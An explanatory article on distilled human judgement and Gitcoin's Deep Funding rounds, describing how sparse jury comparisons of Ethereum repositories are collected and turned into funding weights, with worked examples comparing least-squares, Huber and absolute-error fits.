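# Training Models to Fill In the Missing Judgements of a Small Human Jury

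## The idea: a few human answers, many predicted ones

Distilled human judgement is a method for making many decisions from a few careful human answers. People answer a small sample of the questions, machine-learning models answer all of them, and the model whose answers come closest to the human ones is used for the rest. The usual illustration is a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and finishes only 100. Several models each grade all 1,000. The teacher compares their grades with her own on the 100 she marked, then uses the closest model's grades for all 1,000.

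The arrangement depends on two conditions. First, the people who build the models must not know which 100 assignments the teacher marked, or they could work carefully on those and guess at the other 900. Second, the 100 must resemble the rest of the pile. If the teacher marked only the early work, she would learn little about how a model handles late work by comparing its grades with hers.

Few people could say what share of a computer network's success belongs to one piece of software, but many of the network's developers could say which of two pieces matters more, and roughly by how much. So the human answers in this field are often comparisons. A comparison is one person's answer about one pair of items, often with a multiplier, such as "A is 4 times as important as B". The person who gives it is a juror, and all the jurors together are the jury. The goal is to give every item a weight,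 which is its share of the total credit or money, with all the weights summing to 1.

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 45 items make 990 pairs, 98 make 4,753 and 1,000 make 499,500. If fifty jurors each answer ten questions, they produce 500 comparisons. Covered items appear in at least one available comparison, and uncovered items appear in none. A stand-in model predicts what jurors would have said, and people use its predictions in place of the jurors' answers.

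### Summarising, predicting and deciding

Three jobs are easily confused: summarising the answers jurors gave, predicting the ones they did not give, and using the predictions to make a decision. Suppose a jury has said that A is 4 times as important as B and that B is twice as important as C, but nobody has compared A with C or mentioned D.

Summarising the answers means fitting one set of weights to them. Here A, B and C are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, which gives weights of about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. The arithmetic is easier with the logarithm of each multiplier, called the log-ratio, because multiplication becomes addition: log 4 + log 2 = log 8. If another juror says that A is only 3 times as important as C, no set of weights fits all three answers, so the summary has to be a compromise.

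The summary puts A at 8 times C, an answer that no juror gave. This assumes only that the jury is consistent. D is harder because the existing comparisons can't place it, so a model has to use outside information, such as how many developers use D, and guess how jurors respond to such facts. Any weight D receives comes out of the other three, so a bad prediction about an uncovered item also distorts the weights of the covered ones.

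Deciding how to divide the money is a separate step from predicting the jury's judgements. Giving A 73% of the money because its weight is 0.73 is a policy, and it can be a poor one even if the model predicts the jury's judgements exactly. For example, a funder might reasonably give less to a very important project that already has a rich sponsor.

The companies that train chatbots work from sparse human comparisons too. No laboratory could pay people to rate every response that a chatbot produces during training. Instead, people see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and the laboratory trains a second network, called a reward model, to give each response a score that fits those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each item one hidden score and explains comparisons by score differences:

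P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer A, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The reward model then scores new responses that no person has read, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. A reward model is therefore a stand-in model too, but the laboratory fits it directly to the human comparisons, whereas the teacher uses her marks to choose among models that other people built.

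### Where the proposal came from

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed distilled human judgement in a November 2024 blog post about info finance. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition of info finance, which is to pick a fact worth knowing and then design a market that elicits it from traders. In an election market, traders bet on the winner and everyone else can read the price as a forecast.

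Distilled human judgement applies this to facts about what a trusted but slow procedure would decide. *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, from the blockchain-based arbitration service Kleros, traces the term to Buterin's post and gives an expert appraisal, a jury and a review as examples of such a procedure. Traders or models predict the procedure's verdict on every question, but it runs on only a few, and those real verdicts determine who predicted well.

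Kleros argues for aiming at a human verdict, even though a statistic would be easier to get, because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. If decisions depend on a number such as GDP, people will try to improve the number rather than what it measures. A judge can look at the result afterwards and call it good or bad without first writing a formula for "good".

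Buterin had in mind using AI for very large numbers of small questions, each worth little by itself. According to Coinlive's version of his post, *From prediction markets to info finance*, markets on such questions tend to work badly because a skilled trader will not spend days on analysis to earn a few hundred dollars. An AI trader costs so little to run that even a market with $10 in trades could yield fairly good information, and any subsidy per question would be small.

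In a February 2025 essay, Buterin developed the same division of labour, describing AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. People supply a small amount of high-quality judgement, and AI systems extend it to far more decisions than people could make. He proposes having many AI systems compete, with no single one at the centre.

Advocates of this approach compare two imaginary companies. In the first, a single model trained on the executives' data decides on budgets and promotions. Employees can only ask for a different decision, and any change to the model needs a core team's permission. In the second, any team or outside contractor may submit a model that answers the same questions the executives face. The executives decide some of the questions themselves, and the models that agree with them best are used to decide the rest. If the leading model has a flaw, someone can submit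 a better one to replace it. Open competition may also be more politically acceptable. People who object to a central committee distributing a community's money have the same grounds to object to a central model, but they may accept a result they dislike if it comes from a process that anyone could enter.

This kind of competition opens prediction to more participants, but the same people still make the judgements, and somebody still chooses the jurors, writes the questions and sets the scoring rule. Advocates also offer the method as a contribution to AI alignment. They cite Paul Christiano's definition, which says an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A contest measures only whether a model's answers match the operator's on the questions the operator happened to answer, which is narrower than Christiano's definition.

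### Deep Funding

Deep Funding is the main attempt to put the proposal into practice. It divides money among the open-source software that Ethereum relies on. Each piece of software is kept in a repository, a public store of its code, and most repositories build on others, called their dependencies. Together they form a graph in which each point is a repository and each line, or edge, links a repository to one of its dependencies. The edge's weight is the share of the credit for the repository that belongs to that dependency. In the original design, described in Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), anyone may submit a model that proposes weights for the whole graph, which had about 40,000 edges in the first version. A jury spot-checks a random sample by saying which of two dependencies deserves more credit. The model that best matches the jury's answers, or a blend of several models,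 then sets the weights used to divide the money.

Accounts of the initial funding differ. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) reports a $200,000 prize pool from Buterin. Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source projects, reports $250,000: $170,000 for the software projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for open-source model submissions. The first contest offered $30,000 in prizes and closed on 30 June 2025. Its entrants described their methods in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*.

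According to the timeline in *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, the organisers then narrowed the task. A second contest, with $25,000 from the Ethereum Foundation and a deadline of 30 September, covered only the relative weights of 45 core repositories. A prediction market on the same repositories ran alongside it. *Deep Funding*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, made the market the centre of the new design. It also changed the spot-check so that the jury would look at edges whose price had swung widely or that somebody had paid to have evaluated. This directs scarce jurors to the edges with the most doubt or interest, but it gives up the random sample, which was the simplest assurance that the checked questions resemble the unchecked ones.

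*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a later update from the operators, reports the results of this 2025 trial. Expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among the 45 repositories, and the organisers have published 628 of those comparisons. Model builders could train on some of the comparisons and see how they ranked on others through a public leaderboard. The organisers held out a third set, which they used only to score the models for the final leaderboard and prizes. Held-out comparisons guard against overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of the answers it has seen and so does worse on new ones. The contest drew 30 entries, and the winner's predictions determined each repository's share of a sum of money.

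Traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions in the market. Ten of the model builders traded with a subsidy; five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 to make trading possible and got about $38,000 back. The net cost was about $6,000, or roughly $130 per repository, for one set of weights. This is a modest sum, but the trial did not test Buterin's $10 markets.

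Gitcoin's 24th grants round, GG24, raised the amount at stake to $350,000 and was the first round in which a model helped decide which projects could take part. The operators carried over 44 repositories from the trial and gathered 201 new candidates, from which the model that had won the trial contest picked the top 80. The operators then removed projects that had no recent activity or described themselves as applications, which left 53. They also added the repository that runs Deep Funding itself, for a total of 98. This is the most consequential use of a stand-in model, because jurors compare only the repositories in the round. Any project that the model wrongly ranked below the top 80 never reached a human judge.

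For the money itself, GG24 combines three sets of predictions:

- the weight of each of the 98 repositories;
- its originality, meaning the share of its money that it should keep and not pass on to its dependencies;
- the weight of each dependency within the share passed on.

The operators' example is go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum. With a weight of 0.1, it would receive $35,000. At an originality of 80%, it would keep $28,000, and its dependencies would split the other $7,000. All three figures come from market prices, but Gitcoin states on the round's page that an evaluator's judgement may override the market if the organisers suspect manipulation or prices swing too much.

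At the time of the update the jury had given about 500 answers: 200 comparisons of the 98 main repositories, 50 judgements of originality and 240 on dependencies. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez asks why the organisers, if they mean to gather comparisons that link all the projects anyway, don't pay the projects based on those and skip the prediction market. He has a point for the 98 main repositories, because 97 well-placed comparisons are enough to put 98 items on one scale. A plain summary of the jury's answers would therefore already produce weights, though noisy ones.

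The objection fails lower down the graph. The round covers 3,677 dependencies, and 240 judgements of two items each can cover at most 480 of them, about 13%. At least 87% therefore have no judgements to summarise, and any weight they get is a prediction. Gasquez also suggests a variant modelled on chatbot training, in which a few significant human answers would be used to choose and reward the final models, without trying to derive every weight from the jury.

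The operators planned to close GG24 when Gitcoin's next round, GG25, ended. They would then publish the evaluations, settle the traders' profits and losses, and fix each repository's share. The contest to predict the weights of the 98 repositories closed on 19 June 2026. After that date, one entrant, writing as wizofoz09 in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, was still waiting for the final ranking. It is unclear whether the market has since settled or whether the $350,000 has reached the repositories.

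## What to ask the jury, and how many answers to collect

The contest, the market and the payments in Deep Funding all depend on a few hundred answers from jurors. Before collecting any, the organisers have to decide whether jurors will rate projects or compare them, whether a comparison needs a multiplier, which pairs each juror should see, and who can be a juror.

### Ratings or comparisons

A rating is a score for a single item, such as 7 out of 10. Only 98 ratings are needed to cover 98 repositories, and nobody has to plan which items to pair. But people use scales differently. One juror may give a 7 to a project that another would give a 9, and the same juror may mark more harshly after seeing a few excellent projects. Asking a juror to compare two items removes much of this problem, because a juror who is generous to everything is equally generous to both.

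Recent studies mostly favour comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge paintings in both formats and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the judges' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Comparisons gave higher agreement in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and quality judged. The gain was smallest for colour and among the largest for overall merit, which is encouraging for Deep Funding because it asks for an overall judgement.

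In a study in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people decided which of two captions fitted its picture better. On average, any two participants agreed on 95% of the comparisons. They agreed more, and worked faster, than when they rated captions directly. The questions were easy, though, since the majority's choice matched the reference answer every time. Other questions have no reference answer, such as whether a programming language matters more to Ethereum than a program that runs the network.

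*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two language models judge two traits of written advice, either by scoring each piece alone or by comparing pieces directly. The researchers estimate that separate scoring would need about seven judgements per piece to be as reliable as 1.6 comparisons. But separate scores were already fairly reliable for the advice's general quality, so how much labour comparisons save depends on the question.

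### Winner only, or a multiplier as well

The simplest comparison is to ask jurors only which item matters more. Gasquez prefers this format in *Deep Funding*. He argues that if jurors also have to say how much more it matters, their answers depend on the order in which they see the projects, and differences in personal scale affect the results again. Two jurors with the same opinion may say "3 times" and "10 times", and the one who gives the larger number then has more influence on the weights.

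An answer that names only the winner doesn't show how large the difference is. If every juror puts A above B, A could be 1.1 times as important or 100 times. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap from how often jurors disagree, so when they are unanimous the estimate grows without limit, even if every juror thought the difference was slight. This matters a great deal when the scores will be used to divide money.

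The operators kept the multiplier in GG24 for a related reason. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they feared that asking jurors only to pick winners would spread the money too evenly and reward projects that split their code into several repositories. If all repositories receive similar shares, a project with three of them gets about three times as much as a project with one. Splitting can also hurt a project, because jurors are supposed to judge each repository on its own, whatever they think of the organisation behind it. The operators mention Grow the Pie, whose code sits in three repositories, none strong enough to qualify alone. They say a pilot that asks only for winners would be worth trying.

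The multipliers from the first trial were not very trustworthy. Allan Niemerg, who took charge of collecting jury answers for GG24, reviewed them in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors' median stated multiplier was 5, but the scale that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors overstated differences by a factor of about 3. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, as 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once Niemerg reconciled this answer with all the others, Solidity received roughly 25% of the funding. The app never showed jurors how their answers would affect the funding, so it is unclear whether the juror wanted this result.

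Part of the gap between 5 and 1.8 may come from disagreement, without any exaggeration. Niemerg also found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. Suppose ten jurors compare A and B. Six say A is 5 times as important and four say B is 5 times as important. Averaging the log-ratios gives

(6 − 4)/10 × log 5 = 0.2 × log 5,

which is a ratio of 5^0.2, or about 1.4. All ten jurors said 5 and may have meant exactly that, yet the fitted ratio is 1.4. Answers from a single person would be a cleaner test of exaggeration. A juror who says that A is 5 times as important as B, and B 5 times as important as C, ought to say that A is 25 times as important as C. If the answer is 5 again, the juror is probably using the number to mean "clearly more".

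### How many pairs, and which ones

Even with no repeats, 700 comparisons would leave 290 of the trial's 990 possible pairs unjudged. GG24 had collected 200 comparisons by the time of the operators' update, enough to cover at most about 4% of its 4,753 possible pairs.

A fitted scale can fill in the other pairs only if the comparisons link every repository to every other, either directly or through a chain of other repositories. If jurors compare programming languages with each other, and programs that run the network with each other, but never a language with a program, their answers contain no information about how much the languages deserve as a group. The weights would fit the answers just as well if every language's weight were multiplied by ten, because the ratios between languages would stay the same.

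Covering every repository takes fewer comparisons than linking them all. A jury could cover all 98 repositories with 49 comparisons, but this would leave 49 unconnected pairs. Linking them all takes at least 97 comparisons. Umer Farooq, who describes his contest entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, recommends counting the unconnected groups before fitting a model, and using a prior estimate for any repository that isn't linked to another. If a model already gives every repository a weight, unconnected pairs can still be used to check it, since each pair provides a check on one ratio. Organisers need the links when they derive weights from the answers themselves, as they do to score the GG24 contest.

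The accuracy of the estimates also depends on which repositories the jury compares. Suppose the 97 comparisons form a chain, with each repository compared only with the next, and the errors in the log-ratios are independent and of the same typical size. Errors build up with the square root of the number of steps, so the estimated log-ratio between the two ends has a typical error √97, or nearly 10, times that of a single comparison. If jurors are typically off by a factor of 2, the ratio between the ends is typically off by a factor of about 900. If the jury instead compares every repository with the same central one, any two are at most two steps apart, and their ratio is typically off by a factor of at most about 2.7. Both designs need 97 answers, but the second requires a central project that every juror knows well.

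GG24's way of choosing pairs led to uneven coverage of the repositories. An entrant writing as Ash in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* examined a release of 171 comparisons and found that they left out 39 of the 98 repositories. Drawing 171 pairs at random would have left out about three on average. The held-out comparisons may cover some of the 39 missing repositories, but jurors in this round partly chose which repositories to judge, and the app steered them towards the top of the list. The operators wanted this concentration, arguing that the top ten repositories receive more money than the other ninety or so combined and so should have more accurate weights.

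Random pairs cover many projects and sample the questions fairly, but jurors spend time on obvious pairs and on projects they have barely heard of. When jurors choose what to compare, their answers are better informed but cover fewer projects.

In active sampling, an algorithm chooses which pairs to ask about. After each batch of answers, it refits the scores, estimates the uncertainty in the difference between each pair's scores, and chooses the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. If jurors name only winners, it will tend to choose close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a juror prefers A. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, because the answer is almost certain in advance.

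With multipliers, even a lopsided pair is informative, and the most useful question is often a direct comparison of two items linked only by a long chain of other comparisons. If five items, A to E, are compared in a chain and each comparison has error variance v, the log-ratio between A and E has variance 4v. Repeating the comparison of A with B would lower this only to 3.5v, while comparing A with E directly would lower it to 0.8v. Farooq proposes choosing comparisons by how much they reduce the variance of the weights, which also directs questions towards the projects with the most money at stake.

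Gasquez points to Rank Centrality, a method for scoring items from comparisons, and to results showing that the number of comparisons needed for n items grows like n log n if the network of comparisons is well connected. For 98 items, n log n is about 450, and for 1,000 items it is about 6,900, compared with 499,500 possible pairs. These figures show the rate of growth and are not targets, because the number needed also depends on how noisy the jurors are and how precise the weights must be.

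Active sampling has its own risks. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well it works depends on the assumptions it makes about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. A program that assumes jurors are consistent could keep asking about a pair that is uncertain only because people can't make up their minds. Active sampling also doesn't produce a random sample, so a funder would have to draw one separately for testing models.

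### How far jurors agree

The published counts of the first jury's work differ. A volunteer who had helped to design the comparison process analysed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors, made between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025. Niemerg counts about 650 from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. The operators report 700 comparisons and made 628 public. When a reader found only 407 in the contest files, the operators replied in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that this number left out the held-out comparisons. The counts seem to cover different periods and selections, so a percentage calculated from one set may not hold exactly for another.

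The volunteer's 611 comparisons came from two tasks. In one, 30 jurors made 402 comparisons among 35 of Ethereum's direct dependencies, all major projects. In the other, 21 jurors made 209 comparisons among 144 pieces of software that those projects use, ranging from critical libraries to small scripting utilities. To measure agreement, he took the pairs that exactly two jurors had judged and ignored the multipliers. The two jurors chose the same winner in 63% of the 60 such pairs among direct dependencies, and in 89% of the 28 pairs in the more varied group.

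These samples are small. The 95% interval around the 63% runs from about 51% to 74%, and chance agreement would be 50%. The interval around the 89% runs from about 73% to 96%. It makes sense that jurors agree more when items differ more, but the higher figure may make the process look better than it is. Niemerg says the comparisons at this lower level largely failed because the lists mixed important libraries with formatting packages and test tools, and comparing the two kinds was absurd. A funder can learn little from agreement on such questions about how jurors would divide money between serious candidates.

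The volunteer's 63% agreement means 37% disagreement, which is close to Niemerg's 40%. The three-point difference is well within the sampling error, and the two men may have counted different sets of answers.

Nor does 63% agreement mean that each juror is right only 63% of the time. Suppose that each pair has a side most experts would take, and each juror independently takes it with probability p. Two jurors agree if both take that side or neither does:

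p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

The solution is p ≈ 0.76, so a single juror would agree with the broader body of experts about three times in four. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three jurors would do so about 85% of the time, and the majority of five about 90%.

Research on chatbots and speech also finds that one rater is rarely enough. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) examined people's preferences between responses in text and in audio. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. For a single rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio, both poor. Moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and good reliability took about nine. For audio, the researchers recommend recording strength of preference on a continuous scale, because people who give only a winner may favour whichever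 recording they heard last, and nobody can correct for that afterwards.

GG24 had too few comparisons to repeat many of them. Its 200 comparisons would be enough to judge 66 pairs three times each, but 66 pairs can't link 98 repositories. Spreading the comparisons over a well-connected network partly makes up for the lack of repeats, since indirect paths between two repositories provide more evidence about how they compare.

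Giving jurors more time seems to help less than adding jurors. While designing the trial, the organisers heard suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes per pair. Jurors took a median of 2.8 minutes for direct dependencies and 1.3 minutes for the more varied software. Among direct dependencies, slower jurors gave neither larger nor smaller multipliers, and when two jurors judged the same pair, they rarely disagreed by much. This evidence is weak because the volunteer inferred thinking time from the gap between successive answers, which included typing an explanation, and harder pairs presumably took longer anyway. There were also no correct answers to compare against, so we can't tell whether slower jurors were more accurate.

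People also give different answers to the same question at different times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) treats this as a problem for any method that builds a model from people's stated preferences. When a survey asks each question only once, researchers can't tell a passing whim from a settled conviction. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

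The study covered only ten people, and they were judging chatbots, but the result suggests that Deep Funding's multipliers could be useful even if jurors inflate them. A large multiplier may at least mark an answer that the juror would give again. Dropping every weak preference, as that team did, would discard important comparisons here, because much of the money depends on close calls between major projects. A less drastic precaution would be to repeat one or two questions for each juror some days later, which would show how much of the 40% disagreement comes from people who are unsure of their own view.

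### Who answers, and how to keep them answering

For the trial, the organisers invited experts by name. They knew whom they were asking, but they spent much of their time persuading people to take part, and Gasquez objects that outsiders can't check the diversity of a secret jury. GG24 opened the work to anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account. A committee of three then reads the submitted comparisons and accepts those with strong written reasons. This moves the organisers' discretion from choosing jurors to choosing answers, and the operators acknowledge that the committee holds significant power.

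The written reasons can also show what jurors care about. Ash found that this included market share, real usage and how hard a project would be to replace, and regretted not studying the reasons sooner.

Niemerg built a new app, Verdict, to collect the answers. A juror first picks the three repositories that seem most valuable. The app then offers seven more at random, and the juror can exchange any of them for another. If a juror had weighed all 98, picking three would imply 285 comparisons, because each of the three beats each of the other 95. But several jurors worried that they didn't know the whole list, so the implied comparisons deserve less trust than explicit ones.

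The juror then compares pairs, and can skip a pair and return to it later. The operators ask for ten comparisons and three judgements of originality. A short AI-written summary beside each repository describes what it does and how widely people use it. Jurors praised these summaries more than any other feature. Verdict also displays an AI model's answer, which may help jurors calibrate their multipliers but may also sway them.

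Two other question formats did badly. Jurors disliked naming the least valuable repository, so Niemerg dropped the question. He also hoped they would point out projects of similar value, because close pairs are very informative. Jurors found searching the list for a similar project harder than judging a random pair, so it is better to have an algorithm find the close pairs.

For dependencies, Niemerg gave up comparisons. He had an AI program search each repository's code to see which dependencies it used, which cut the number of repository-dependency pairs from 13,099 to 5,314. Maintainers, the people who look after a repository, now see a table of suggested weights and change the ones they think are wrong. A maintainer who would once have faced 70 dependencies now corrects perhaps four to seven entries. Several maintainers said that the AI had correctly picked out the most critical few,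 though one still raised a dependency's weight considerably because of its role in planned work that the AI didn't know about. However, an entry that a maintainer leaves alone is weaker evidence than a weight that the maintainer supplied unprompted.

Even so, few people finished. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation both shared the launch announcement, but after about three months Verdict had roughly 50 logins and 20 jurors who had completed everything. Ten comparisons from each of those jurors would account for the 200 the operators reported. Most of the data came from people the organisers already knew and had messaged personally. The best data, including almost all the judgements on dependencies, came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who leads the round, went through the app with a maintainer in person or on a call.

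Niemerg concludes that motivation was the main obstacle, more than the app's design. He recommends making a repository eligible for money only after someone from the project completes the evaluation. If all 98 projects complied, the jury would gain 980 comparisons, nearly five times what GG24 had collected. These would come from people who know the software well, but each of them would have a project competing for the same $350,000.

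## Turning scattered comparisons into one set of weights

No matter how the organisers recruit jurors, they get a few hundred comparisons that contradict each other and cover some pairs several times but most pairs not at all. To divide the money, they need a single weight for each repository.

Averaging each repository's results can mislead, because the average depends on the opponents. *Aggregating Quantitative Relative Judgments* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with marathon times. Bob runs Boston in 4:11, New York in 4:18 and Chicago in 4:01, an average of 4:10. Charlie runs only Chicago, the fastest course, in 4:09. Charlie has the better average, yet Bob beat him by eight minutes in the one race they shared. Similarly, a repository that jurors happened to compare only with go-ethereum would look weak. Fitting all the comparisons at once corrects for this by taking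 the opponent in each one into account.

### From multipliers to weights

The procedure has four steps.

1. Turn each answer of the form "A is r times as important as B" into its log-ratio, ln r.
2. Give every item an unknown score s, and treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the difference between two scores: s_A − s_B = ln r + error.
3. Choose the scores that make the total error as small as possible. In least squares, the total is the sum of the squared errors.
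4. Raise e to the power of each score and divide by the sum of the results, w_A = e^(s_A) / Σ e^(s_k), so that the weights are positive and sum to 1.

Suppose jurors give five answers about three items. In one answer, A is 4 times as important as B. In two, B is 2 times as important as C, and in the other two, A is 2 times as important as C. These can't all be right, because the first three answers together imply that A is 8 times as important as C.

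In a least-squares fit, each item's score is the average of the values that its own comparisons imply. With C's score set to 0, this gives

s_A = (s_B + ln 4 + 2 ln 2) / 3

s_B = (s_A − ln 4 + 2 ln 2) / 3

The solution is s_A = 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04, and s_B = 0.5 ln 2, or about 0.35. The exponentials are 2.83, 1.41 and 1, so the weights are about 54%, 27% and 19%. By these weights, A is twice as important as B and 2.8 times as important as C. The fit matches none of the five answers exactly.

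One entrant in the 2025 contest, duemelin, applied the same method to 374 comparisons among the 45 repositories, as described in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. The largest weight went to EIPs (16.8%), which holds proposals for Ethereum's standards, followed by go-ethereum (15.7%) and Solidity (10.5%). The mean squared error was 4.22, so a single scale describes this jury only roughly. The square root of that error is about 2.05, which means the fitted ratio typically missed the juror's stated multiplier by a factor of about 8, even though duemelin had fitted the scores to these same answers.

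### The missing constant

The comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. This is harmless for a single connected network, since the constant cancels out in step 4. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, settles the constant by fixing one chatbot's score at 1,114. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) fixes the same chatbot's score at 0, which has no effect on the ranking.

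If the network has separate pieces, each piece has its own undetermined constant, and step 4 removes only one of them. Software will usually print a full set of weights anyway. A team of entrants from Bhutan fitted the trial data with ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on large scores. The penalty fixes the remaining constants by making the scores in each piece average zero. A typical solver that starts with every score at zero does the same.

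Suppose the example had two more items, D and E, and a single answer that D is 4 times as important as E. Nobody has compared either of them with A, B or C. With a very small ridge penalty, D gets about 34% of the money, A 31%, B 15%, C 11% and E 9%. D comes first because it beat E and because the calculation makes the two groups equally important on average, although no juror expressed that opinion.

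One more comparison, such as D against A, would replace the assumption with evidence. Another entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* connected the network with comparisons made by AI agents and added the jurors' answers for guidance. The entrant was surprised that the jurors' answers did not improve the leaderboard score.

### When jurors name only a winner

Many entrants call the log-ratio method a Bradley–Terry model, but the classical Bradley–Terry model uses only the winner of each comparison. Its fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, chooses the scores that make the observed winners most probable. The log-ratio method calculates the gap between two scores from the size of the multiplier and can use a single answer.

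The fitting method affects how much one answer can change the scores. In the Bradley–Terry fit, an answer pushes two scores apart with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual winner. An expected win with p = 0.99 exerts a force of 0.01, while an upset with p = 0.01 exerts 0.99. This force never exceeds 1, whereas in a least-squares fit of log-ratios the force is proportional to the error and has no upper limit.

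Unanimous answers still push the classical model's estimates apart without limit, as they would in the five-answer example, where A wins every comparison and C loses every one. Practitioners prevent this by penalising large scores, or by adding an imaginary win for each side to every pair the jury has compared. Both methods pull the weights towards equality, with a strength that someone has to choose.

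### One answer of 999

If the juror who said that A was 4 times as important as B had said 999 times, the log-ratio would rise from 1.4 to 6.9, and least squares would give A 89%, B 3% and C 8%. C would get nearly three times as much as B, even though two jurors said that B was more important than C and nobody said the opposite. Lowering B's score is one of the two ways to shrink the huge error on the A–B comparison, and it reduces the total squared error even though it contradicts both jurors who compared B with C. If these three items were sharing GG24's $350,000, this one answer would cut B's payment from about $94,000 to about $10,000.

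Huber loss limits such damage. For an error u and a threshold δ, it is

½u² if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − ½δ) if |u| > δ.

The Huber loss treats small errors as least squares does, but grows linearly once an error passes a threshold δ, so beyond that point an answer's influence on the weights stops growing. With δ = 1, the example gives weights of about 60%, 22% and 18%, and any multiplier the juror gives above about 7.4 has the same effect on them.

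Xu and colleagues choose scores to minimise the weighted sum of f(|s_A − s_B − ln r|) over all the answers, in the notation used here, without fixing the loss f. If f is the absolute error, the A–B answer in the example has no effect. The other two pairs have two answers each, compared with one for A–B, and the fit satisfies those four exactly.

| Loss | Weights of A, B, C if the juror says 4 | Weights of A, B, C if the juror says 999 |
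|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 54%, 27%, 19% | 89%, 3%, 8% |
| Huber, threshold 2 | 54%, 27%, 19% | 76%, 10%, 14% |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 54%, 27%, 19% | 60%, 22%, 18% |
| Absolute error | 40%, 40%, 20% | 40%, 40%, 20% |

Raising the Huber threshold from 1 to 2 puts C above B. A loss that flattens even more than absolute error would make wild answers hardly matter, but it can also make the best scores hard to compute. Xu and colleagues prove that with f(t) = t^p, the best scores are quick to compute when p is at least 1, but the problem is NP-hard when p is below 1, meaning that no efficient method is known for solving it in general.

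The 999 is a real juror's answer when comparing Solidity with Remix, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* links it to Solidity's 25% share of the funding. According to kronosapiens, the voting app accepted multipliers up to 1,024, so this was almost the strongest answer the juror could give. Relative to the jury's median fitted ratio of 1.8, an answer of 5 has a log error of about 1.0, and 999 has a log error of about 6.3. Under least squares, the 999 would pull on the scores about six times as hard as the 5 and add nearly 40 times as much to the total squared error.

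Huber loss can still produce weights that look unreasonable. The pilot used it, and Gasquez notes in *Deep Funding* that the EIPs repository received 30%, which jurors did not find reasonable. Duemelin's least-squares fit gave the same repository 16.8%, but the two fits may have used different comparisons, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole difference.

Huber loss could explain some of this, because it can also widen a gap between weights. Take the ten jurors from the previous section, six of whom say that A is 5 times as important as B while four say the reverse. Least squares gives a ratio of 1.4, Huber loss with threshold 1 gives 2.6, and absolute error gives 5. Limiting the influence of distant answers protects the weights from a single unusual juror, but it also reduces the minority's influence when the jury is divided.

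### Who chooses the loss

The jurors' answers are the same in every row of the table's right-hand column, but A's share ranges from 40% to 89% depending on the loss. The choice of loss is therefore a decision about who gets money. It determines how much influence a juror gains by feeling strongly, and whether a divided jury produces similar payments or a clear winner.

The Deep Funding organisers made that decision, and for a while they had two formulas. Their forum proposal, *Deep Funding*, announced Huber loss for the prediction market and squared error for the contest, both on log-ratios. Traders and contest entrants were predicting the same jury on the same 45 repositories, but the two formulas could turn the jury's answers into different weights. For GG24, Farooq's contest write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes the target as a Huber fit of the jury's answers.

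In *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, Gasquez (2025) lists what he wants from a formula for measuring how well a set of weights agrees with a jury. It should use all the comparisons, resist outliers, penalise an extreme split such as 99 to 1 when the jury is divided, and have no parameters to tune. Huber loss doesn't meet the last requirement, because someone has to set its threshold. Gasquez says the formula greatly affects how much money projects get and how much modellers and traders earn, so he asks for a clearer process on who chooses it and why.

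He tentatively suggests two standard scores for predicted probabilities, neither of which needs a threshold. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, and log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. But if organisers apply them only to winners, they discard the multipliers and lose the protection the operators wanted against spreading money too evenly.

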